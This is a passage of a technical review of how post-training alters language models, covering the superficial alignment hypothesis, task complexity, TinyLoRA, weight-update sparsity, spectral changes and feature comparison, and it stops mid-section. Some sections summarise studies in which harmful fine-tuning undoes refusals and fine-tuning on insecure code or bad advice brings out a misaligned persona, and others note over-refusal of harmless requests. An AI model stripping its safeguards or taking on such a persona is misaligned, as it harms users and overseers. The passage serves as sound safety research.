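In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used benchmarks with right answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%.

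They also varied the amount of training data. Accuracy P rose roughly as a power of the number of examples D (P ∝ D^(1/b)), with b fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, accuracy would double with 16 times as much data. They then used GPT-4o to sort wrong answers by type of error, for models trained on no examples, 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

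That is strong evidence against the claim that a few examples suffice. It is weaker evidence that post-training adds capabilities, because the models may have been learning to use existing abilities more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility. They also stress that the total number of mistakes correlates closely with the number of reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 for mathematics in the 8B model). But it correlates almost as closely with formatting errors (0.93), and with four training sizes that difference means little.

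One study tested knowledge using questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. A model already trained on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the base model did, so post-training can add knowledge too.

### Training only the output head

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the stylistic part of alignment by changing only a base model's output head, the matrix W that multiplies the final internal state h to give a logit for each token in the vocabulary. They froze every layer and trained an addition ΔW to this matrix, so that the logits became (W + ΔW)h, minimising the KL divergence from the aligned model's predictions. They counted whatever the new head could reproduce as superficial, because the head reweights tokens without changing how the layers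 process the text.

The table gives their results for Llama 2. The "prompt only" row uses Lin and colleagues' method, which puts a few example answers before the question and involves no training.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K solved, 7B | Harmful answers, 7B | GSM8K solved, 13B | Harmful answers, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 66% | 6.6% | 80% |
| Prompt only | 4.9% | 7% | 17.7% | 5% |
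| Trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 84% | 11.4% | 82% |
| New output head | 14.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 0% | 32.4% | 0% |

The new head produced all of the safety gain and, across both model sizes, 58% of the gain in mathematics. It also produced 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. In one mathematics problem, the model with the new head began with "To find", as the chat model did, and got all three subtotals right, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

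This is a fairer comparison of refusal and mathematics than most because each row uses the same starting model and intervention for both. In the 7B model, the prompt alone achieved about 90% of the safety gain and 6% of the gain in mathematics. The safety test is less demanding, however, because it doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. The improvement in mathematics shows that the new head didn't make the model refuse everything, but the model may still have refused harmless requests that look dangerous.

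"Superficial" here also describes where the change is, not how much information it holds. The output head of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, 4,096 for each of 32,000 tokens. The frozen layers still contribute to the new behaviour, because once the head has produced "To find", they process those words and continue from them.

### Task complexity

Examples, weights and prompts are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all to bits. They define a task T by a probability distribution over inputs x and a function S that scores each answer. A program's score on the task is its average S over those inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

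C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length, the shortest length becomes C(T_δ | θ). The difference, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that otherwise need a long program need only a short one given a pretrained model.

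Suppose the task is to solve grade-school word problems, and we have three programs that use the same model:

- A 3,000-bit script that passes the problem straight to the model scores 30%.
- The same script with four solved examples, at 150 bits each, has 3,600 bits and scores 70%.
- A script that loads a stored adapter (a small set of extra weights) has 10 million bits and scores 75%.

Then C(T_70% | θ) is at most 3,600 bits and C(T_75% | θ) at most 10 million. The true values may be lower, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. The solved examples take few bits because the program uses the model itself to compress them. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a 150-token solution takes 150 bits if each token has a probability of 0.5. The random list of product codes would take as many bits with the model as without it, since pretraining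 cannot have taught the model which codes somebody would later pick.

The real measurements resemble the invented ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three pretrained models, which solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K without adaptation. A 4,358-bit program raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of that program must be ordinary Python, because the scripts for the methods that could fit into it take 2,832 or 3,704 bits. That leaves at most about 1,500 bits, or under 200 bytes, for mathematics.

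Gaining the last few points takes a much longer program. For two smaller models, the table shows the best score any program reached with the pretrained version and how long that program had to be.

| Pretrained model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 58.4% | 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 GB) |
| SmolLM3 3B, IFEval | 49.6% | just over 10⁷ bits (1.3 MB) |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 67.6% | 5 × 10⁶ bits (0.6 MB) |
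| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 68.5% | 2.5 × 10⁷ bits (3.1 MB) |

With the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the scores. SmolLM3's best scores also rose, to 82.8% on GSM8K and 70.5% on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance reachable and post-training makes the program needed to reach it much shorter. They acknowledge that part of the reduction in program length occurred because both models' post-training included data for these two benchmarks.

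The 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 are probably a large overestimate. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about that much space, so the best program seems to have stored a complete new copy of the model. A program that instead stored the compressed training data (about 3 × 10⁷ bits) and repeated the training should do about as well.

Including the score in the definition resolves some of the disagreement with Raghavendra and colleagues, because a few hundred bytes can produce most of the improvement and more data can still raise accuracy further. The definition also distinguishes where a model is changed from how much information the change needs. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output head of Olmo 3 7B, as Chen and colleagues had done with Llama 2, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate.

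### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

If mathematical reasoning takes so little information, it should be possible to train it with very few weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this to an extreme. Ordinary low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs at least three million trained numbers in Llama 3 8B. Their method, TinyLoRA, first splits each weight matrix W into its main directions, UΣVᵀ, and keeps the strongest two. It then changes the matrix to

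W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ,

where the matrices P are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v. Many matrices can share the same v, so 13 numbers can alter weights throughout the network while taking up only 26 bytes. A change can thus hold very little information without being confined to one part of the model.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning (RL) on 13 parameters, and 83% after supervised fine-tuning on 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues report a score of 76% before training in this comparison but 88.2% elsewhere, using another group's evaluation, so the gain from RL could be either 15 points or less than four. Their broader test is more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K, the average score rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2 with 196. Training all 7.6 billion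 parameters gave 55.2.

They attribute RL's advantage to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an example, including incidental wording. In RL, all the useful information is in the rewards, and k attempts marked right or wrong provide at most k bits. Their GSM8K run made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts each, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

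Less extreme experiments support the same conclusion. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only steering vectors, which are added to the residual stream, and matched fully RL-trained models on standard mathematics benchmarks. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that the last layer's vector acts mainly on the first token of the answer, favouring words such as "To" and "Step". *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matched an RL-trained model on two benchmarks with an adapter trained on 100 problems. The adapter made up 0.27–0.49% of the weights, which would still be millions of numbers in a model with billions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between pretrained and fully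 fine-tuned models, and closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

A capability can therefore need little information, at least in mathematics and with a suitable model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and Llama models with fewer than five barely improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Finding a short program can also take a lot of computation. The 26 bytes came from tens of thousands of attempts at problems, and neither a count of trained numbers nor task complexity includes that computation.

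### Unlocking and teaching

Twenty-six bytes cannot hold a method for solving word problems, so they can only select something the model already contains. Morris and colleagues offer one theory, that the model already has the knowledge and training changes the style, for example by making answers longer. If so, a short program would be evidence about pretraining more than about the behaviour that fine-tuning adds.

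Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure to help separate unlocking a capability from teaching one. The model meets the training examples one at a time. Before it trains on each, we record how many bits it needs to encode the correct answer, then add these up and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

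EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test.

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode answer yᵢ to question xᵢ under the model's weights at that point, θᵢ₋₁, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average number of bits per answer on unseen examples. Suppose four answers take 8, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model needs 1 bit for each new answer. The excess description length is 12 − 4 = 8 bits, and seven of them come from the first example. A model that had to learn the task from scratch would need many bits per answer for many more examples, so its total would be much larger. If the answers are random, the expected total is zero, however long the training, because nothing the model memorises helps with new questions.

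One example can have a large effect because it can show the model which task it should do. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for the answer "4" or the description "a simple addition problem". If a model can already do 1,024 tasks, an example that rules out all but one removes 10 bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues make this argument with simplified mathematical models. These models also learn format before capability, much as Raghavendra and colleagues observed. *Bits That Count* applies the measure to real language models and finds that unlocking an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from one example.

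The training method doesn't determine whether post-training has created a capability or elicited one the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself, while RL that stays close to the starting model may only amplify existing behaviours.

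### Refusal and character

Fine-tuning may likewise unlock refusals and characters. A base model has seen many apologies and sarcastic remarks in its training text, and a few examples can be enough to bring out such behaviour. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) trained models on a single refusal and restored the safety they had lost in earlier fine-tuning. The gradient from that refusal pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from a whole batch of safety examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) made reasoning models refuse with 10 examples, but the models repeated fixed templates. A training set containing only harmful requests also made them refuse many harmless ones.

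*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a similar case involving character. Qwen2.5-32B already had a misaligned persona before the fine-tuning under study. Training only a low-rank addition to the weights on insecure code brought the persona out, but training all the weights on the same data did not.

All these models had already been through post-training, so the examples may have brought out behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. *SafeSteer* (2026) needs only 100 samples, but it assumes the model can already refuse, which purely pretrained checkpoints cannot do, according to its limitations section. The 13-number result has the same weakness, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned. The prompt experiment with Llama 2 is better evidence about pretraining, because a base model without safety training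 stopped giving most of its harmful answers after a few examples in the prompt.

Whether refusal needs more or less information than mathematics seems to depend heavily on the pretrained model. A prompt barely improved Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score, while a program of about half a kilobyte raised Olmo 3 32B's to 72.2%. Nobody seems to have measured the task complexity of refusal or of a character on these newer models, and the result would depend on the scoring. If only refusals of harmful requests count, the shortest program prints "Sorry" every time and needs no language model. The score would also have to reward answers to harmless requests that look dangerous, which the models trained by Nguyen and colleagues often refused. A one-line instruction might maintain a character well for a few exchanges, but prompted characters tend to fade, so maintaining one for 100 rounds could take a longer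 program.

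## Which weights change

Unlike TinyLoRA, which trains 13 numbers, ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. To find out what it did change, researchers count the weights that differ from the starting model's, measure how far they moved, and look for a pattern in the differences.

### Sparse and dense updates

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. A weight counted as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, so the first range covers DPO and other preference methods as well as training on mathematics.

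The changed weights were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of them. The exception was the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the internal states and hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had stayed the same in the original run. The new DPO model matched the original in 94.0% of its weights. For PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the figure was 90.5%. Both new models scored slightly higher than the originals, so training evidently didn't need to change the frozen weights. But researchers only know which weights to freeze after finishing a full training run.

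The updates also had nearly full rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank of the updates was over 99% of the maximum, whereas LoRA keeps the rank of its updates low. An update with nearly full rank isn't necessarily complicated, because rank counts every direction equally, however small its contribution. For example, an update that changes only three entries in a 3 × 3 matrix has full rank if no two of them share a row or column.

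Stable rank is more informative here than ordinary rank. It is the total squared change divided by the squared change along the strongest direction. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) reports an average stable rank of about 11 for the PRIME model, while the ordinary rank is in the thousands for most matrices. The strongest direction therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the squared change. This may partly explain why low-rank methods can do nearly as well as training all the weights.

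### Data, step size and rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text the model was already likely to write, which requires little change. They tested this by looking at SFT on a model's own correct answers and DPO on answers unlike its own. The table shows the share of weights that stayed the same.

| Method | Data close to the model's own output | Other data |
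|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.4% and 91.2% | 6.8% |
| DPO | 81.4% | 6.8% and 7.7% |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between SFT and DPO. One model in the wider comparison fits the explanation less well. Its developers trained it with ORPO from a Mistral base model, on answers the model had not written, yet 76.9% of its weights stayed the same.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised it during reinforcement learning, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

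Zhu, Zhang and colleagues explain the sparsity partly by rounding, which can make a weight that moved slightly look unchanged. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart. If training moves a weight by 0.00005 from one of those values, rounding moves it back and the saved model shows no change. They also cite work in which the sparsity mostly vanished when the weights were stored in 32 bits. They argue that rounding hides these small changes but doesn't determine which weights get only small ones, because the training software they examined does its running calculations in 32 bits.

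Rounding also affects the count of unchanged weights. A tolerance of 0.00001 is small enough to detect every stored change in weights larger than about 0.002, but it can miss changes in smaller weights, whose possible values are closer together. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues therefore counted any change in the stored value. On a newer set of models, they found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RLVR still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but the low end of its range was much lower than in the earlier results.

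Longer training changes more weights, up to a point. During the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell and then levelled off at around 80%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME and had 86% of its weights unchanged. But among models that started from the same 1.5B checkpoint, the two trained longest had the fewest unchanged weights, 38.4% and 36.3%, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for the others.

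### A count of 98%

By contrast, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, found that about 97.8% of the weights differed from the base model in each of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, two trained with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. The total size of the change varied by less than 1.5% across the three. They concluded that SFT and reinforcement learning behave differently because of their objectives, not because of how much they change the weights.

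Tolerance, number format and training length can't explain the conflict. Bai and colleagues used 14B checkpoints released by Huan and colleagues. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured checkpoints from the same release, so training length is the same in both studies, and found 68.3% of the weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 18.8% after SFT. A stricter tolerance would not resolve the conflict, because Zhu, Zhang and colleagues already counted every change that bfloat16 can store. A comparison in 32 bits might have picked up many tiny changes, but the total change should still have been much smaller after reinforcement learning than after SFT, because reinforcement learning used a learning rate 50 times lower.

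The most likely explanation is that Bai and colleagues subtracted the wrong model. Qwen's developers released both Qwen3-14B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-14B, and Huan and colleagues started from the base version. If Bai and colleagues subtracted the post-trained version instead, all three differences would consist mostly of the gap between the two releases. They name the base model as their reference, so this is only an inference from the numbers. It is particularly odd that the same share of normalisation weights, exactly 55.23%, changed in all three versions, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning hardly changes such weights.

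Suppose the two releases are 10 units apart, and that reinforcement learning moves the base model by 0.2 units and SFT moves it by 1, in unrelated directions. Measured from the wrong release, the two changes look like the same update, with lengths of 10.00 and 10.05 units and a cosine above 0.99 between them.

Qi, Tang and Zhu found this pattern in the same pair of models. They list Qwen3-14B, not the base version, as the starting point. They measured weight changes of 8.25% after reinforcement learning and 8.4% after SFT, with a cosine of 0.98 between the main parts of the two changes. The cosine was 0.146 or less in every other pair of separately trained models they compared. They conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning produce nearly identical updates when data and computation are matched. Measuring both changes from the wrong starting model seems a simpler explanation, so it would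 be unwise to draw conclusions from this pair.

### Reshaping, rotation and routing

Counting changed weights doesn't show what the change does to a matrix. For that, several groups use the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. The weight matrix maps each column of V to the corresponding column of U, multiplied by the corresponding singular value on the diagonal of Σ. The singular values together are called the matrix's spectrum.

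Qi, Tang and Zhu use the starting matrix's own directions to describe the weight difference ΔW:

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀.

The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing links between input and output directions, which is called reshaping. The off-diagonal entries link an input direction to a different output direction, which is called rotation. The part of ΔW that cannot be written as U₀PV₀ᵀ is called routing. It lets inputs that previously had no effect change the output, or produces outputs in directions that the matrix could not reach before. The squared sizes of the three parts add up to the squared size of ΔW.

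A small example has a starting matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its input and output directions are simply the two axes. Fine-tuning changes the first diagonal entry by 0.1 and the entry to its right by 0.2:

W₀ = [3, 0; 0, 1], W₁ = [3.1, 0.2; 0, 1].

The 0.1 is reshaping, since it strengthens the first link. The 0.2 is rotation, because the second input now also affects the first output. Rotation accounts for 80% of the squared change (0.04 out of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05), but it has very little effect on the singular values. They are now about 3.107 and 0.998, while the diagonal change alone would have given 3.1 and 1.

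A square matrix like this one has no routing because its two directions already cover every possible input and output. If the matrix had a third input with zero weight, and fine-tuning raised that weight to 0.1, the change would be routing. It would account for a sixth of the total squared change, and rotation's share would fall to two thirds.

### Removing the reshaping

Qi, Tang and Zhu applied this split to 12 training chains, each a base model followed by one or more stages of post-training. The models had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights. For each stage, they rebuilt the fine-tuned model without the reshaping part and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Training had raised the average score by at least one point in 25 of the stages, and in 24 of those, leaving out the reshaping lowered the score by at most 4.3 points. The table shows some of the results.

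| Starting model and training | Before | After | After, without reshaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo 7B, SFT | 9.6 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT | 7.3 | 61.1 | 62.0 |
| MiMo 7B, reinforcement learning | 9.6 | 49.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, SFT | 21.2 | 60.4 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, PRIME | 35.8 | 42.1 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 31.3 | 49.2 | 28.9 |

A limit of 4.3 points means little when training added only a few points. PRIME raised the 7B model's score by 6.3 points, and more than half of that gain disappeared without the reshaping. The result is most convincing for models such as MiMo, where the gain was very large and almost all of it remained.

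Reshaping also made up at most 1.1% of the squared change in all but two of the tested stages. Removing such a small part of an update might do little harm whichever part it was, so Qi, Tang and Zhu compared removing the reshaping with removing a random part of the same size. The comparison was informative only for the two stages with substantial reshaping, where the results were opposite. In Qwen3 8B, removing the reshaping lowered performance by 4.3 points, while removing a random part lowered it by 15.2, so reshaping mattered less than its size would suggest. In the 1.5B model, removing the reshaping did more harm than removing a random part.

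That 1.5B model is the only exception among the 25. It was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Without the reshaping, it repeatedly revised its reasoning and often never reached an answer. It wrote "Wait" an average of 171.7 times per response, up from 46.4. Reshaping therefore seems to have helped control how often this model stopped to reconsider.

After reinforcement learning, either rotation or routing alone could often recover most of the gain. Results after SFT were less consistent. For Qwen3 8B, rotation alone gave a score of 9.5 and routing alone 9.7, both well below the untrained model's 21.2, but together they gave 56.1.

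### Does SFT distort the spectrum?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had found a clearer difference between the two training methods. In their comparisons, RLVR left the singular values almost unchanged and turned the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both considerably. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured the change in the singular values as a fraction of the whole weight change for the 1.5B model that learned from DeepSeek-R1. The fraction was about 32% for that SFT stage and about 2% for the long RLVR run that followed.

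Qi, Tang and Zhu, by contrast, found no clean separation between SFT and reinforcement learning, and reported that the singular values barely changed in any stage. Their main measure, the cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training, always exceeded 0.9999. But scaling all the values equally, for example by doubling them, would leave the cosine at exactly 1. The cosine also depends mostly on the largest values.

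*GRRR*'s other measurements agree better with those of Zhu and colleagues. For each matrix, *GRRR* measures the largest change in any singular value as a percentage of the largest singular value. On average this was 7.9% for the 1.5B model's SFT and 8.6% for Qwen3 8B's, but under 0.04% for reinforcement learning after SFT. Those two SFT stages are also the ones with substantial reshaping, and they supply most of the evidence that SFT distorts the spectrum. The remaining SFT run that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used is Qwen3-14B's, for which *GRRR* probably has the wrong starting point.

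The other SFT stages in *GRRR* had little reshaping. Olmo 3's SFT changed the weights by about 25%, nearly as much as Qwen3 8B's 29%, but reshaping made up only 0.3% of the squared change. SFT seems to distort the spectrum in some cases, particularly when a model learns from a much stronger model's reasoning, but not in many others.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues also weakened the claim that reinforcement learning protects the spectrum. A small random change to a large matrix barely affects its singular values, because only a tiny share of the change falls on the diagonal of P. The team compared the spectrum-changing part of each update with that of a random change of the same size. For RLVR, it was 1.02 to 1.35 times as large, depending on the type of matrix, so RLVR preserved the spectrum no better than a random change would. For the SFT that preceded it, the ratio was between 89 and 1,364.

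The two groups agree that the gains from reinforcement learning hardly depend on changes to the singular values. Zhu, Cong and colleagues restored the starting model's singular values after RLVR but kept the new directions, and most of the gain remained. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with its singular values fixed from the beginning. It needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400.

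### Does safety have its own region?

If refusal depended on its own small set of weights, developers could protect those weights while training the rest. Early evidence suggested this might be possible. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that refusals in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-chat depended heavily on about 3% of the weights, which had little effect on general ability. When they analyzed directions in the weight matrices instead of individual weights, the figure was about 2.5% of the ranks.

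Even three percent of seven billion weights is about 200 million. When Wei and colleagues froze these weights, further fine-tuning could still undo the model's refusals unless it was very light. They suggest that the fine-tuning creates new paths around the original safety mechanism.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined whether safety training changes a model's weights in different directions from other training. They used five Llama and Qwen models with between one and seven billion weights. They defined the "alignment update" as the difference in weights between each base model and its developer's aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned versions separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers.

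The first test kept only the part of each new update that lay along the strongest quarter of the alignment update's directions. If those directions were specific to safety, they should matter for harmful training but not for mathematics. For comparison, the test also used the same number of random directions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness as scored from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o-mini.

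| Model | Accuracy before and after full update | Accuracy with alignment / random directions | Harmfulness before and after full update | Harmfulness with alignment / random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 / 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.50 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 / 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 / 1.50 |
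| Llama 2 7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 / 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 / 1.40 |

In the two smallest models, the alignment directions preserved about twice as much of the effect as random directions, for both mathematics and harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply directions in which any update has a large effect.

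The results for the three larger models support that conclusion less clearly. In Llama 2 7B, the alignment directions preserved 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%, though these are approximate because the gains are small and rounded to two decimals. There may therefore be some special connection between the alignment directions and harmfulness, even though those directions preserved a similar share of the mathematics gains.

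A second test compared the updates with each other. For each update, Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions, enough to hold a chosen share of the squared change, and collected them in a matrix Q. The overlap between updates A and B is then

‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / min(k_A, k_B),

where k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one set lies entirely within the other. The floor and a wall of a room, for example, have one direction in common out of two, which gives 0.5. High overlap means little when the sets are large compared with the space. Two random planes in a room would have an average overlap of two thirds.

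All the overlaps were greater than expected by chance. The mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. Ponkshe and colleagues also made their own safety-tuned models by training the base versions only on safe answers. In these models, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. The general findings held when they used DPO for safety training instead.

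Part of the first result could come from the experiment's design. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same model and used the same SFT settings, while the alignment update started from the base model and came from the developer's own training. This difference can't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where both later updates started from the same safety-tuned model. The measure also ignores sign, so two updates that push in exactly opposite directions count as overlapping completely. It can show that safety and mathematics training change the same directions, but not whether one helps or harms the other.

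The two studies of safety can both be right, because they measured different things. Wei and colleagues searched a finished model for weights that refusal depends on and general ability does not. Such weights can exist even if safety training changed most of the network and refusal also relies on many weights it shares with other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues measured where training moves the weights. Their measure gives the most importance to the largest changes, so it could easily miss a small, scattered set of important weights. The freezing experiment fits both studies, because harmful fine-tuning does not have to change the 3% if it can act through widely shared directions.

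### Behaviour or training method?

The large-scale pattern of weight changes seems to depend more on how a model was trained than on what it learned. The share of weights left unchanged varies with how close the training data is to the model's own output, the learning rate and the number format. In the first comparison above, the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, which covers general preferences, left 81.4% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left 68.5% unchanged in one model and 77.0% in another. These three figures are much closer to one another than to the figures for most SFT, whatever its subject.

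Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found the same small changes to the spectrum after reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and web research, and after DPO for instruction following. *GRRR* found that the balance between rotation and routing depended mostly on the shapes of a model's matrices. The split was about 73% rotation and 26% routing in both Olmo 2, trained on general instructions, and DeepSeekMath, trained on mathematics, after SFT and after reinforcement learning.

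Which weights change also depends partly on how the starting model happens to arrange its computations. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that began from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, on average, about 58% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance. They then rewrote two layers of another model so that the same computation used different weights. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others.

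There could still be a finer pattern specific to each behaviour, since two updates with the same sparsity and the same amount of rotation can do entirely different things. But an audit using only these overall measurements would show more about the training recipe than about the behaviour.

There is almost no evidence about which weights change when a model is trained to have a persona. These studies trained models on mathematics, reasoning, coding, general instruction following or work as agents, and the safety studies add refusals and harmful answers. None compares the weights before and after training for a consistent character. The misaligned persona appeared after low-rank training but not after training all the weights. This also suggests that the training method matters, but it doesn't show which weights hold a persona.

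The character training by Maiya and colleagues would be a good way to test whether an update is sparse because the training text is close to the model's own output. Its SFT stage used transcripts that the model had produced itself, in character. If closeness explains sparsity, training all the weights on those transcripts should change relatively few of them, and training the same character with human-written text should change many more. If both updates were equally sparse or equally dense, with the same learning rate and number of steps, that would suggest that the kind of behaviour matters.

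## Which layers and features change, and whether late layers work alone

Weight differences mostly reflect how developers trained a model. The model's internal states are more closely tied to its behaviour, because they vary with each prompt and researchers can often work out what they represent. If refusal, character and mathematics relied on different concepts or layers, comparing these states before and after fine-tuning should show it.

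### Listing the features that differ

A single number in the residual stream rarely means anything by itself, because a model represents far more concepts than the stream has numbers and spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an internal state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

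Each d is a fixed direction, its f is how active that direction is at the current token, and b is a constant. Nearly all the f's are zero. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 65,536 directions, with 100 active at a time. Researchers call the directions features and interpret each one by reading the texts that activate it most.

The simplest way to compare two models is to describe both with one autoencoder and pick the features whose activity differs most. This is the first step of the method in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that, after fine-tuning on bad advice, several of the features that rose most were related to misaligned characters and several that fell most were related to a helpful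 assistant. Both groups affected the model's behaviour. But the autoencoder came from the base version of GPT-4o, so its features could only cover concepts that the base model already represented.

A crosscoder can in principle find new concepts, because it learns one dictionary from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain how it works. For a given text, each feature has the same activity f in both models but a separate direction in each, d_base and d_chat. If only the chat model uses a feature, d_base should shrink to zero length. The usual score compares the two lengths:

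Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

If d_chat and d_base both have length 2, the score is 0.5, which means the models share the feature. If d_base instead has length 0.1, the score is 0.975. Features that score above 0.9 count as "chat-only".

### Features that only looked new

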